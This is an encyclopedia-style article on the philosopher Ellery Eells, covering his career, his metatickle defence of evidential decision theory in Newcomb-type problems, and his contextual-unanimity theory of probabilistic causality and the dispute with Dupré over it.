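# Ellery Eells (1953–2006): his career and his work on decision, causation and evidence

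## Who was Ellery Eells, and what problems did he work on?

Ellery Eells (1953–2006) was an American philosopher of science who taught at the University of Wisconsin–Madison from 1980 until his death. He worked on decision theory, which studies how a rational person chooses under uncertainty, on the relation between causes and probabilities, and on how evidence supports hypotheses. In much of this work he distinguished facts that are merely good evidence for something from facts that help bring it about. In the first of his two monographs, *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), he defended an older form of decision theory against critics who wanted to build causal notions into it. In the second, *Probabilistic Causality* (1991), he asked what it means for a cause to make its effect more likely.

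### Career

The fullest account of his life is in Eells and Fetzer's *The Place of Probability in Science* (2010), a collection that became his memorial volume. It opens with tributes by Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, his colleagues at Wisconsin, and Paul Weirich, a fellow decision theorist. Eells grew up in Los Angeles and took undergraduate degrees in mathematics and philosophy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he was the outstanding graduating senior in philosophy in 1975. He received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1980.

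His dissertation, *Newcomb's Paradox and the Principle of Maximizing Conditional Expected Utility*, dealt with a puzzle about choice that had divided decision theorists for a decade. Charles Chihara supervised it. Weirich, who read it early, remembered thinking that it would "make a huge splash". Eells's book *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) grew out of the dissertation. In the preface, he acknowledges discussions with Ernest Adams, a Berkeley philosopher best known for work on conditional statements, and with Brian Skyrms, who had developed his own causal theory of decision. Eells wrote that talking to Skyrms had inspired and corrected many of his views on that theory. Richard Jeffrey, who had developed the theory Eells was defending, and David Lewis, one of its main critics, sent comments and unpublished manuscripts.

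Apart from a one-year visiting position at North Carolina State University, Eells spent his whole career at Wisconsin. Weirich mentions his tenure, and the memorial volume's contributor notes give his final rank as professor, but neither gives the date of a promotion. The American Philosophical Association awarded him its Franklin J. Matchette Prize in 1995 for *Probabilistic Causality*. By then he had received a Guggenheim fellowship and an award from the American Council of Learned Societies, and members of the Philosophy of Science Association later elected him to its governing board. He died on August 10, 2006, aged 52.

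### Collaborators and standing

In his first years at Wisconsin, Eells worked most closely with Sober. In 1983 they published "Probabilistic Causality and the Question of Transitivity", on whether a cause of a cause must also be a cause of the final effect when causes only make their effects more probable. More than twenty years later, Forster wrote that the paper was still widely cited. Sober recalled in his tribute that Eells would find a problem in one of Sober's drafts, Sober would try to fix it, and Eells would read the new version and tactfully report that the old problem was still there or that a new one had taken its place.

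Branden Fitelson took his first course with Eells in 1991, on confirmation theory, the study of how evidence supports hypotheses, and was still working on the subject fifteen years later. In his tribute, Fitelson calls Eells "one of my most cherished mentors". Another former student, Will Seaman, thanks Eells for supervising his doctorate, but Fitelson does not say that Eells supervised his. Fitelson and Eells later wrote two papers on how to quantify the strength of evidence, "Measuring Confirmation and Evidence" (2000) and "Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support" (2002). With Sober and Martin Barrett, they also wrote *Models and Reality* (1999), a review of Skyrms's book on the evolution of the social contract.

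Philosophie.ch's bibliography *Ellery Eells* lists two earlier collections that he co-edited. *Probability and Rationality* (1991), edited with Tomasz Maruszewski, contains studies of L. Jonathan Cohen's philosophy of science. *Probability and Conditionals* (1994), edited with Skyrms, is in honour of Adams, whom Eells had thanked in his first book.

Eells himself co-edited the memorial volume with James Fetzer. They had finished it before Eells died, including an introduction written mainly by him, and Fetzer then published it in his honour. Two of the fourteen chapters are Eells's own papers, one on what a theory of objective probability has to achieve and one on how particular events cause others. The other contributors include Skyrms, Sober, Fitelson, Weirich, Daniel Hausman and Wolfgang Spohn, and their subjects range from fitness in evolutionary biology to learning in networks.

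Friends and colleagues wrote much of that book, so it is better evidence of their affection for Eells than of his influence. The same is true of *Ellery Eells is dead* (Harry 2006), a notice by a member of the Wisconsin department who recalled arriving in Madison "entirely intimidated" by Eells's work. *Towards an Epistemic Theory of Probabilistic Causality* (1996), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Rochester, is stronger evidence of his influence because it is critical of him. It attacks what it calls the received view of probabilistic causality and singles out Nancy Cartwright, Paul Humphreys and Eells as its proponents. Twenty years later, Cambridge University Press reissued *Rational Decision and Causality* in its Philosophy Classics series, with a new preface by Skyrms, who had been on the other side of the argument.

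### Degrees of belief and expected utility

Eells worked in the Bayesian tradition, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief. These degrees can be inferred from the person's choices. For example, someone who prefers a holiday to a book token, and would rather stake the holiday on rain tomorrow than on a home win in the football, must think rain more probable than a home win. Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and others developed this idea into theorems showing that if a person's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, then there are probabilities and utilities (numbers for how desirable each outcome is) that reproduce those preferences exactly.

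The probability of one thing given another is a conditional probability. The probability of *O* given *A*, written P(*O*|*A*), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that *A* holds:

P(*O*|*A*) = P(*O* and *A*) / P(*A*).

To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if one performs the act, and adds up the results. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, illustrates this with an example adapted from Jeffrey. A dinner guest must bring one bottle of wine and has forgotten whether the hosts are serving chicken or beef. The guest's utilities are these:

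| | Chicken | Beef |
|---|---|---|
| White wine | 10 | −10 |
| Red wine | 0 | 10 |

If the guest thinks chicken is 60% likely whichever wine they bring, white has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 and red has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the guest should bring red. But the hosts may adapt the menu to the wine. If chicken is 90% likely given white and only 30% likely given red, white has an expected utility of 9 − 1 = 8 and red has 0 + 7 = 7, so the guest should bring white.

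On this theory, an act is rational relative to the beliefs and desires the person actually has, so the guest's choice can be rational even if the guest's beliefs about the hosts aren't sensible. For the same reason, Eells remarks that the theory applies to a monster's deliberation as well as to a saint's.

He also points out that decision theorists had disagreed about which probability to use in the sum. Some used the probability of the outcome conditional on the act. Others used the unconditional probability of the state of the world in which the act would lead to that outcome, or the probability of a statement of the form "if I did this, that would result". Which probability is used hardly matters at the dinner party, because the wine is informative about the menu only insofar as it influences the menu, but it matters a great deal when an act is a sign of something it cannot influence.

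### Common causes and screening off

Two things can tend to occur together without either affecting the other, because a third thing causes both. The standard example is a barometer. Suppose there are 100 days with low air pressure and 100 with high. On the low-pressure days, the needle drops on 90, a storm comes on 80, and both happen on 72. On the high-pressure days, the needle drops on 10, a storm comes on 10, and both happen on one.

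Over the whole period, the needle drops on 100 days, and 73 of those are stormy. It stays up on the other 100 days, and 17 of those are stormy. A falling needle therefore raises the probability of a storm from 0.17 to 0.73, which makes it excellent evidence. But among low-pressure days, a storm comes on 72 of the 90 days when the needle drops and on 8 of the 10 when it stays up, which is 80% in both cases. On high-pressure days, the figure is 10% in both cases. Once the pressure is known, the needle adds no information about the weather.

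Air pressure is the common cause of the needle's fall and the storm. It screens them off from each other, meaning that they are correlated overall but independent once the pressure is fixed. Nobody who understood this would try to prevent storms by holding the needle up, but someone who looked only at the overall conditional probabilities, 0.17 against 0.73, would seem to have a reason to do so.

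### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick brought this difficulty into decision theory in 1969 with a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and may take either both boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor in whom the agent has enormous confidence has already forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that the agent would take both.

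Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, and let utility be measured in dollars. Using probabilities conditional on each act, the sums are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000;
- two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Taking one box looks far better. With these prizes, the predictor only has to be more than 50.05% accurate for one box to come out ahead in the calculation.

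The principle of dominance conflicts with this. In Eells's formulation, a person who must do either *A* or *B* should do *A* if the choice does not causally affect which of two states of affairs obtains and the person is better off doing *A* in either state. These conditions hold in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now will change what is in the opaque box. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing.

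The case is like that of the barometer. If we fill in the story in the natural way, some trait or habit of mind in the agent leads to both the forecast and the choice. Taking one box is then a sign that the million is there but doesn't cause it to be there, just as a falling barometer doesn't cause a storm.

Philosophers responded by separating two rules. Under evidential decision theory, one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, computed from the probabilities of outcomes given the act. Eells calls this the principle of maximizing conditional expected utility, or PMCEU. Under causal decision theory, one should choose an act for what it can be expected to cause, ignoring what it is merely a sign of. A causal decision theorist facing the boxes uses the same probability *q* that the million is already in place for both acts. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × *q*,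 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

By 1982 there were several versions of the causal theory. Skyrms recalls in *Preface to this edition* (2016) that Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and Lewis had used statements about what would happen if one acted, while he had divided up the possible causal backgrounds of the choice. With some auxiliary assumptions, he writes, these all turned out to be the same theory. He adds that Jeffrey, whose own theory had come to be called "evidential", also thought that the causal theory gave the right answer.

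Eells believed that the right choice in Newcomb's problem was to take both boxes and that PMCEU was the right rule. Most philosophers who shared the first belief had given up the second, and they had a strong reason. Newcomb's story is far-fetched and intuitions about it differ, but critics of PMCEU had devised more ordinary decisions with the same structure, in which almost everyone agrees that the counterpart of taking both boxes is correct. If PMCEU gave the wrong answer in those cases, the Bayesian account of rational choice was in trouble, and Eells called this a "formidable challenge". He replied with a version of the tickle defense, arguing that PMCEU gives the same answer as causal decision theory once one takes into account what agents know about their own beliefs and desires.

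### From decision to causation

In the preface to *Probabilistic Causality* (1991), Eells writes that his interest in probabilistic causality "arose naturally" from his work on Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory. He had learned from Newcomb's problem that the evidential significance of one factor for another, which he also calls its "average" probabilistic significance, need not match its causal significance.

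The barometer example shows what "average" means here. The jump from 0.17 to 0.73 comes from combining high-pressure and low-pressure days, and it disappears when we look at each kind of day separately. Causal decision theorists had to distinguish these two kinds of significance to say what an agent should do. Philosophers who want to define causation in terms of probability must also distinguish them to say which correlations are causal, and Eells noticed that the techniques were much the same.

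Five of the six chapters in the 1991 book deal with type-level causation, which holds between kinds of factor in a population, as in "smoking causes cancer." The last chapter, by far the longest, deals with token-level causation, which holds between particular events, as in "this man's smoking caused his cancer." Eells thought this chapter probably contained the book's most novel proposals.

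## How did Eells argue that an evidential decision maker takes both boxes?

### The cholesterol case

In chapter 4 of *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells sets out the more ordinary counterparts of Newcomb's problem. The one he returns to later is about cholesterol, and in it a man is deciding whether to eat eggs benedict. The man believes that rich food does not harden the arteries, but that a lesion hardens some people's arteries and also leads them to eat rich food.

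Suppose that having the lesion costs him 100 units of utility and the meal is worth 5. He thinks he has an 80% chance of having the lesion if he eats the eggs and a 20% chance if he doesn't. Under PMCEU, the sums are:

- eating: 5 − 0.8 × 100 = −75;
- abstaining: −0.2 × 100 = −20.

He either has the lesion or he doesn't, and abstaining won't remove it. Either way, he is better off by 5 if he eats, but under PMCEU it seems he should abstain.

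In *A general defense of PMCEU*, chapter 7 of the book, Eells considers a reply that Skyrms had discussed in 1980, later called the tickle defense. Suppose the lesion makes people eat rich food by producing a distinctive tickle in their taste buds, and the man knows this. He notices whether he has the tickle before he orders, so he knows whether he has the lesion. If he has it, eating is worth −95 and abstaining −100. If he doesn't, eating is worth 5 and abstaining 0. PMCEU recommends the eggs either way, because the tickle screens off the meal from the disease.

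But most stories of this kind contain no tickle. A gene or a habit of mind can influence people without producing any sensation, so Eells needed a substitute for the tickle that every rational agent would have.

### From the tickle to the metatickle

Eells based his argument on the agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational agent to an act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act the best choice, and that the agent believes this. A lesion may make a man love eggs benedict, for example, but it doesn't make him order them against his own judgment.

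Khan (2023) sets out the argument in symbols in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let *C* be the common cause, *A* the act, *S* the state that the agent cares about, and *T* the metatickle, which is a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires.

1. *C* affects the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Given *T*, it therefore makes no further difference to the probability of the act: P(*A*|*T* and *C*) = P(*A*|*T* and not-*C*).
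2. The agent knows *T*, so *T* has probability 1 and drops out: P(*A*|*C*) = P(*A*|not-*C*).
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways. If *C* is irrelevant to the act, the act is no evidence of *C*: P(*C*|*A*) = P(*C*|not-*A*).
4. The act was evidence of *S* only because it was evidence of *C*, so it is no longer evidence of *S* either.

The man doesn't have to find out whether he has the lesion. Suppose he notices how much he wants the eggs and concludes there is a 70% chance that he has it. If ordering them would give him no more evidence about the lesion, eating is worth 5 − 70 = −65 and abstaining −70.

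One objection is that the common cause could affect how people reason as well as what they want. The lesion might make its carriers bad at maximizing expected utility, so that a poor decision would be a symptom of it. Eells replied, in a passage that Khan quotes, that the agent will consider any such influence insignificant, because his training, genetic make-up and whatever else made him rational will overwhelm it. This is plausible for the lesion, but it is a claim about what the agent believes, and an agent could sensibly believe otherwise.

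Eells first gave the argument in chapter 6, for what he called pure Newcomb situations and under assumptions he acknowledged were idealizations. In *A general defense of PMCEU*, he weakened the assumptions and allowed for any number of states and acts. This version also covers mixed Newcomb situations and decisions that aren't Newcomb situations. He offered two theorems to show that PMCEU gives the right prescription wherever causal decision theory does.

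Eells used Skyrms's causal theory as his benchmark. On that theory, one works out how well an act *A* would do given each possible combination *K* of factors outside one's influence, weights each result by P(*K*), and adds them up. PMCEU weights the same results by P(*K*|*A*). If self-knowledge makes P(*K*|*A*) equal to P(*K*) for every *K* and every act, the two sums are identical.

The argument still uses some causal notions, since the agent must have a belief about how the common cause works. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes the tickle defense as a way of emulating causal reasoning by holding fixed a confounder, a variable responsible for a misleading correlation. Vassend argues that this doesn't always work, because the best act is sometimes one that won't influence the outcome the agent wants, and evidential decision theory can never rank such an act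 as best.

Eells discusses the boxes in *Newcomb's paradox*, chapter 8 of the book. Suppose that some trait leads to both the forecast and the choice, and that it influences a rational agent only through beliefs and desires. An agent who knows those beliefs and desires then learns nothing more about the opaque box from the choice itself, so the principle of maximizing conditional expected utility (CEU) favors taking both boxes, by $1,000. Eells's main aim is to show that "one can consistently be both a CEU-maximizer and a 'two-boxer'". He presents three arguments for each choice, mostly without evaluating them, and says that he isn't trying to convince the reader that taking both boxes is right.

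### Imperfect common causes and slips

In the fourth step, Eells assumed that a common cause forms a conjunctive fork with its effects, meaning that it screens them off from each other, as air pressure does with the needle and the storm. Some common causes don't screen off their effects. For example, a lesion might be active in only half the people who have it, and produce both the craving and the disease in that half. Even among people with the lesion, those who order eggs benedict would then be more likely to fall ill.

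Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defended PMCEU without assuming a conjunctive fork. They concluded that the evidential theory rests on assumptions about rational deliberation, not about the nature of causality. In the example of the half-active lesion, if the craving leads people to order the eggs, a man who knows whether he has the craving learns nothing more about the disease from his order.

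But people don't always do what they decide to do. Someone might decide to abstain and then order the eggs by mistake. Eells and Sober therefore required the agent to believe that the direction of any slip is random with respect to the outcome. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) objected with a case devised by Bas van Fraassen.

Van Fraassen's example is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners decide separately whether to confess. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel (1986) assigns each prisoner a utility of −4 if both confess and −1 if neither does. If only one confesses, he gets 0 and the other gets −10. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The prisoners think alike, so each regards his own decision as evidence of the other's. Eells's defense can deal with that correlation, but in van Fraassen's version each prisoner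 also believes that whatever might make him slip would probably make the other slip too.

Suppose a prisoner has decided to confess and believes that the other has decided the same. If he stayed silent after all, this would be a sign that the other had slipped as well. Silence is then worth about −1 and confessing about −4, so PMCEU again favors silence. Self-knowledge doesn't help him, because slips don't come from his beliefs, desires or deliberation.

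Eells and Sober had anticipated cases like this. They argued that an agent who thinks his act will conform to the correlation however he deliberates should not see himself as facing a problem of rational choice. The less appropriate it is to apply a theory of rational choice, the less it matters if the evidential theory goes wrong. Armendt replied that deliberation can be far from pointless even when slips are correlated, and that the evidential theory still fails in those cases.

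Armendt seems to be right about this. Even if slips happened only once in a thousand decisions, PMCEU would still favor silence, since the expected utility of an act doesn't depend on how likely one is to perform it. But the case is strange. Sobel, a critic of Eells's defense, doubted that anyone could plausibly expect a stroke or an accident to strike one prisoner if and only if it struck the other.

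### Agents who lack self-knowledge

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published an early criticism, "Where the Tickle Defense Goes Wrong", in 1983. A 1985 collection on Newcomb's problem reprinted it with a postscript by Jackson about Eells's version of the defense, followed by Eells's "Reply to Jackson and Pargetter". In *Causal Decision Theory*, Eells (1985) calls his version the "metatickle defense".

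David Lewis had raised the problem of self-knowledge in 1981. He granted that a fully rational agent could never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also guide partly rational agents. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are. According to Sobel, Eells himself wrote in 1985 that a decision theory should ideally apply to less sophisticated agents too.

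Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defends Eells against Lewis by arguing that the causal theory is also demanding, since it requires agents to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He argues that to learn which theory is the better guide, we should compare the best version of each, as applied by agents who can use it. He adds, following Robert Stalnaker, that people's knowledge of their own beliefs can be as unconscious or inarticulate as the beliefs themselves.

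This is a fair way to compare idealized theories, but it doesn't help the man with the menu. If he can't tell how much he wants the eggs, causal decision theory still recommends eating them, because eating is better by 5 whether or not he has the lesion. PMCEU may recommend abstaining.

Paul Horwich made a related objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* summarizes. An agent may know that her choice comes from her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce it. If she doubts that she maximizes expected utility, her choice can still be evidence about the prediction. The encyclopedia presents Eells's 1984 paper, "Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation", as a response to it.

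### Deliberation with feedback

In the 1984 paper, Eells treated deliberation as a process that takes time. As Sobel describes it, agents calculate expected utilities, incline toward one act, recalculate given that inclination, and continue until their beliefs and inclinations settle. Eells maintained that by then their acts would be probabilistically independent of anything the acts don't cause.

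Skyrms had cast doubt on this in 1982, and Huttegger considers his argument more fundamental than the complaints about self-knowledge because it grants Eells's premises. Call the difference between the probability of the million given one box and its probability given two boxes "the gap". The expected utility of taking one box minus that of taking both is then

$1,000,000 × gap − $1,000.

One box looks better when the gap is more than 0.001. Skyrms assumed that agents become more confident of choosing whichever act currently looks better, and that the gap shrinks smoothly to zero as they approach certainty about either act.

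Suppose the gap is 0.8 when an agent is evenly split, and shrinks in proportion to the probability of one-boxing times the probability of two-boxing. An agent who starts evenly split will lean toward taking one box, and the gap will shrink until it reaches 0.001, when the agent is about 99.97% sure of taking one box. The two acts then look equally good, so deliberation stops. If the agent became slightly more sure, two boxes would look better and the agent would become less sure again. Skyrms wrote that such an agent is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". With these numbers, only agents who start more than about 99.97% sure of taking both boxes end up certain of taking both.

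In response, Eells kept the second assumption and replaced the first. In his model, agents also have an attitude to the urgency of acting, and those who want to reach a decision avoid being undecided late in deliberation. He argued that this leads them to take both boxes.

Huttegger objects that urgency isn't part of evidential decision theory. Whether people procrastinate or rush is a fact about how they think that isn't reflected in their preferences between the outcomes. On this view, Eells developed a new theory instead of reconciling the old one with its rival. Huttegger also doubts that urgency favors two boxes over one. This second objection seems especially damaging, because an agent who is in a hurry and 99.97% sure of taking one box would presumably just take it.

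Huttegger's own repair keeps Skyrms's first assumption and changes the second. In Skyrms's model, the gap closes only when the agent becomes certain of an act, whereas in Huttegger's it keeps closing as agents learn about their own attitudes, even while they are undecided. An agent who at first leans toward one box may reach the point where the two acts look equally good. Because the gap is still shrinking, taking both boxes then comes to look better, and the agent starts to lean that way. Huttegger shows that the agent ends up certain of taking both boxes from almost any starting point.

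The repair works only if the agent eventually learns by introspection nearly everything about the boxes that she could learn from her choice. Huttegger accepts that she may not, because she may believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can find out by introspection. Such an agent does not act with what Huttegger calls "integrity", because she thinks that something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences what she does. He sees nothing irrational in this belief, at least at first sight.

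With the standard prizes, even very little hidden influence is a problem for Eells's argument. If the agent has finished examining herself and still thinks the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, PMCEU tells her to take one box.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that people could face such a problem. In Neal's scenarios, which need only today's technology, a predictor examines participants and uses statistical patterns to forecast their choices with moderate accuracy. One of Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem is that nothing participants know, including that they feel initially inclined to take one box, should noticeably change their estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given the act they choose.

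That condition rules out what Eells's defense requires. Neal concludes that taking both boxes is rational in these scenarios, as causal decision theory recommends, and that evidential decision theory gives the wrong answer. Eells could reply that careful participants would find their own inclinations informative. Whether they would is partly an empirical question and depends on what the predictor measures.

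### When neither act dominates

In Newcomb's problem and the cholesterol case, one act is better whatever the state of the world. Once the act is no longer evidence about the state, that act is the better choice however probable the state is. Sobel devised the popcorn problem to argue that Eells's defense depends on this feature.

A cinemagoer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She also believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice consciously, when and only when there is popcorn to be had. She is suggestible, and thinks that she will almost certainly go for popcorn if the signal influences her and not otherwise. Sobel describes the outcomes only in qualitative terms, but these utilities fit his description:

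| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −2 | 0 |

Suppose she thinks the chance of popcorn is 0.05 overall, 0.95 given that she goes and 0.01 given that she stays. PMCEU gives going a value of 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 and staying a value of −0.02, so by PMCEU she should go. Causal decision theory uses 0.05 for both acts, which makes going worth 0.5 − 9.5 = −9 and staying worth −0.1, so by that theory she should stay. This seems right, since she has good reason to think there is no popcorn.

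Feedback makes matters worse. PMCEU favors going from the start, so she becomes more confident that she will go, and therefore more confident that there is popcorn. Suppose the probability of popcorn settles at 0.95 whichever act she chooses. Her acts are now independent of the popcorn, as Eells wanted, but going is still worth 9 and staying is worth −1.9. She therefore goes, even though the counter is probably empty.

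If the probability of popcorn is *p* whatever she does, going is worth 20*p* − 10 and staying is worth −2*p*, so going is better whenever *p* is above about 0.45. Independence alone doesn't determine the right act here, although it does in Newcomb's problem. The right act also depends on the value of *p* after deliberation. A causal decision theorist would lean toward staying from the start and become even more confident that there was no popcorn.

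Eells could perhaps say that an inclination produced by calculation is no sign of a subliminal signal, and so should leave the probability of popcorn at 0.05. PMCEU would then recommend staying. But the cinemagoer can't observe the signal, and she would need some way to tell what was producing her inclination. He could also deny that a person moved to act by a hidden signal is choosing rationally, but this invites Lewis's objection again. Sobel thought that Eells might have given up on tickles much earlier if he had not concentrated on problems in which the right act is dominant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further objection from Sobel's later work, that even when the evidential theory recommends the right act, it doesn't do so for the right reasons.

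Khan found a similar limit to Huttegger's repair by applying it to a problem called Death in Damascus. Death, who is good at predicting people's movements, has told a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing lowers her utility by 1. Whichever city she chooses, her choice is evidence that Death will be there. Suppose deliberation removes this correlation and leaves her with a probability *s* that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth 10 − 10*s* and fleeing 10*s* − 1, so she should stay only if *s* is below 0.55. Khan proves that in Newcomb's problem the agent ends up taking both boxes however self-knowledge removes the correlation. In Death in Damascus, the choice can depend on how the correlation is removed, and the evidential and causal theories agree only under further assumptions that Khan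 finds questionable.

Eells argued that causal decision theory had trouble of its own when no act dominates. Armendt discusses an example that Eells published with William Harper in 1987. An agent can choose *A*, *B* or *C*, and a reliable predictor has already forecast whether the choice will be *C*. The utilities are:

| | Forecast: *C* | Forecast: not *C* |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 5 | 1 |
| *B* | 2 | 3 |
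| *C* | 4 | 2 |

For an agent who starts out 40% sure that the forecast was *C*, the causal theory gives expected utilities of 2.6 for *A*, 2.6 for *B* and 2.8 for *C*, so it recommends *C*. But once the agent decides on *C*, they will be almost sure that the predictor foresaw it, and *A* will look better. If they decide on *A*, they will be almost sure that the forecast was "not *C*", and *B* will look better. *B* is the only option that still looks best after the agent has decided on it. Eells and Harper considered *B* the correct choice, and Eells concluded that the causal theory needs metatickles as much as the evidential theory does.

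Armendt disagreed. He thought an agent whose current beliefs favor *C* should choose *C*. If deliberation gives the agent new information, the causal theory can use it like any other information, and the theory is not flawed just because people who learn from their deliberations choose differently from people who don't.

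## When does a raised probability amount to causation?

### Comparing like with like

Causes usually make their effects more likely, but a falling barometer also makes a storm more likely without causing it. Probability-raising also runs in both directions, as Sprenger (2017) notes in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*. If smoking makes lung cancer more likely, finding that someone has lung cancer makes it more likely that they smoked, but the cancer didn't cause the smoking.

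A cause can seem to make its effect less likely. In *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, Hitchcock (1993) describes how this could happen with smoking and asbestos. Suppose that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer from 20% to 25% among people who work with asbestos and from 1% to 5% among everyone else. If 80% of nonsmokers but only 10% of smokers work with asbestos, 16.2% of nonsmokers will get lung cancer, compared with 7% of smokers.

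Patrick Suppes, who published an early probabilistic theory of causation in 1970, required a cause to raise the probability of its effect and allowed no earlier factor to screen the two off. This deals with the barometer but not with the smokers, because here smoking doesn't raise the overall probability at all. Eells's solution in *Probabilistic Causality* (1991), which built on work by Nancy Cartwright, was to compare people whose circumstances are otherwise alike. On his definition, *C* is a positive causal factor for *E* in a population if, in every background context *K*,

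P(*E*|*C* and *K*) > P(*E*|not-*C* and *K*).

*C* is a negative factor for *E* if it lowers the probability of *E* in every context, and neutral if it makes no difference in any context. In all other cases it is mixed. Smoking is a positive factor in the asbestos example because it raises the risk in both contexts.

To construct the contexts, one lists the factors that are relevant to *E* independently of *C*, such as asbestos or a genetic predisposition to cancer. Each context specifies which factors are present and which are absent, so *n* factors give up to 2ⁿ contexts. In *Probabilistic Causal Interaction* (1986), Eells also considered factors that change how *C* affects *E*. These belong on the list even if they neither cause nor prevent *E*.

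Effects of *C* do not belong on the list of factors to hold fixed. Hitchcock's example is a world where smoking causes cancer only by leaving pollutants in the lungs. Among people with equally polluted lungs, smokers would be no more likely than nonsmokers to get cancer, so smoking would wrongly seem not to cause it.

To apply the definition, one therefore has to know already which factors affect *E* and which are effects of *C*, so Eells agreed with Cartwright that causation can't be reduced to probability. He took the four causal relations (positive, negative, mixed and neutral) as primitive and stated which probabilities must go with each. As Weinberger explains in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* (2025), the theory can still be informative because it lets us combine existing causal knowledge with statistics to reach new causal conclusions.

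The probabilities in Eells's decision theory were degrees of belief, but in his account of causation he took probability to be "an objective and a physical relation between event types". Hitchcock reports that Eells "grudgingly" adopted an account in terms of hypothetical limiting frequencies. On this account, the probability of cancer among smokers is the proportion toward which its frequency would settle over an endless series of populations of the same type as the actual one. The actual population could therefore be unrepresentative. Smoking could make cancer more probable even if, by a very unlikely chance, every actual case of cancer were in a nonsmoker.

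### The dispute with Dupré

John Dupré, a philosopher of science, objected in 1984 to the requirement that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every context, which he called contextual unanimity. He imagined that a small minority of people had an unusual constitution that made smoking protect them from lung cancer. In the version of the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique*, the minority has a rare gene. Suppose the risks are these, and that the gene is equally common among smokers and nonsmokers:

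| | Share of population | Risk for nonsmokers | Risk for smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gene | 99% | 1% | 10% |
| With the gene | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.09% | 9.95% |

If smoking made lung cancer about nine times as likely overall but lowered the risk for one person in a hundred, it would be a mixed factor by Eells's definition, and it would be false that smoking causes lung cancer in this population. Dupré added that we will probably never be able to rule out such a minority, so if Eells were right, we would have no good reason to believe that smoking causes cancer.

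Dupré proposed that a cause need only raise the probability of its effect in a fair sample, where other causes are as common as in the whole population. This amounts to averaging over the contexts:

Σ P(*E*|*C* and *K*) × P(*K*) > Σ P(*E*|not-*C* and *K*) × P(*K*).

Eells had commented on Dupré's paper at a 1983 conference, and he published his answer as *Probabilistic Causality: Reply to John Dupré* (1987). He argued that Dupré had overlooked that causal claims are relative to a population. Smoking causes cancer among people without the gene, prevents it among people with the gene, and has a mixed effect in the two groups together. All three statements are true, and they are more informative than the average effect.

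Eells also argued that average effect is "a sorry excuse for a causal concept" because averaging has unacceptable consequences. Suppose smoking lowers the risk of a heart attack from 10% to 6% among people who exercise and raises it from 10% to 16% among people who don't. On Dupré's account, smoking causes heart attacks if fewer than 60% of people exercise and prevents them if more than 60% do. A successful fitness campaign could therefore turn smoking from a cause of heart attacks into a preventive, even though smoking's effect on each kind of person stayed the same.

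Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality: A Rejoinder to Ellery Eells*, accepted this consequence and saw nothing odd in it. If human biochemistry had been different, smoking might have protected the heart, and Dupré didn't see why our exercise habits should matter less than our biochemistry. If smoking protects some subgroup, that fact is worth knowing, but it adds to the claim about the whole population rather than refuting it.

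Dupré then argued that unanimity makes causal claims almost impossible to establish. If 31 factors affect heart attacks, there are 2³¹ contexts, or about two billion, which is comparable to the number of people alive. Many contexts would therefore contain no one, and the rest hardly anyone. A controlled experiment is our best evidence of causation, but it reveals only an average effect. Eells could say that these are merely practical problems, since his probabilities are frequencies in hypothetical populations of unlimited size. Dupré thought this would leave an intolerable gap between what causation is and how anyone finds out about it.

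His deepest objection was to the assumption, which he called "covert determinism", that there is a complete list of relevant factors and that a cause always works in the same direction once they are all fixed. He replied to Eells's remark about sorry excuses that "perhaps it is God who owes us an apology".

Dupré seems to have the stronger argument about what people mean when they say that smoking causes cancer. Someone who doesn't know whether they have the gene also needs the average to decide whether to smoke. Skyrms's causal decision theory, which Eells used as his benchmark in 1982, weights the contexts by P(*K*) in the same way.

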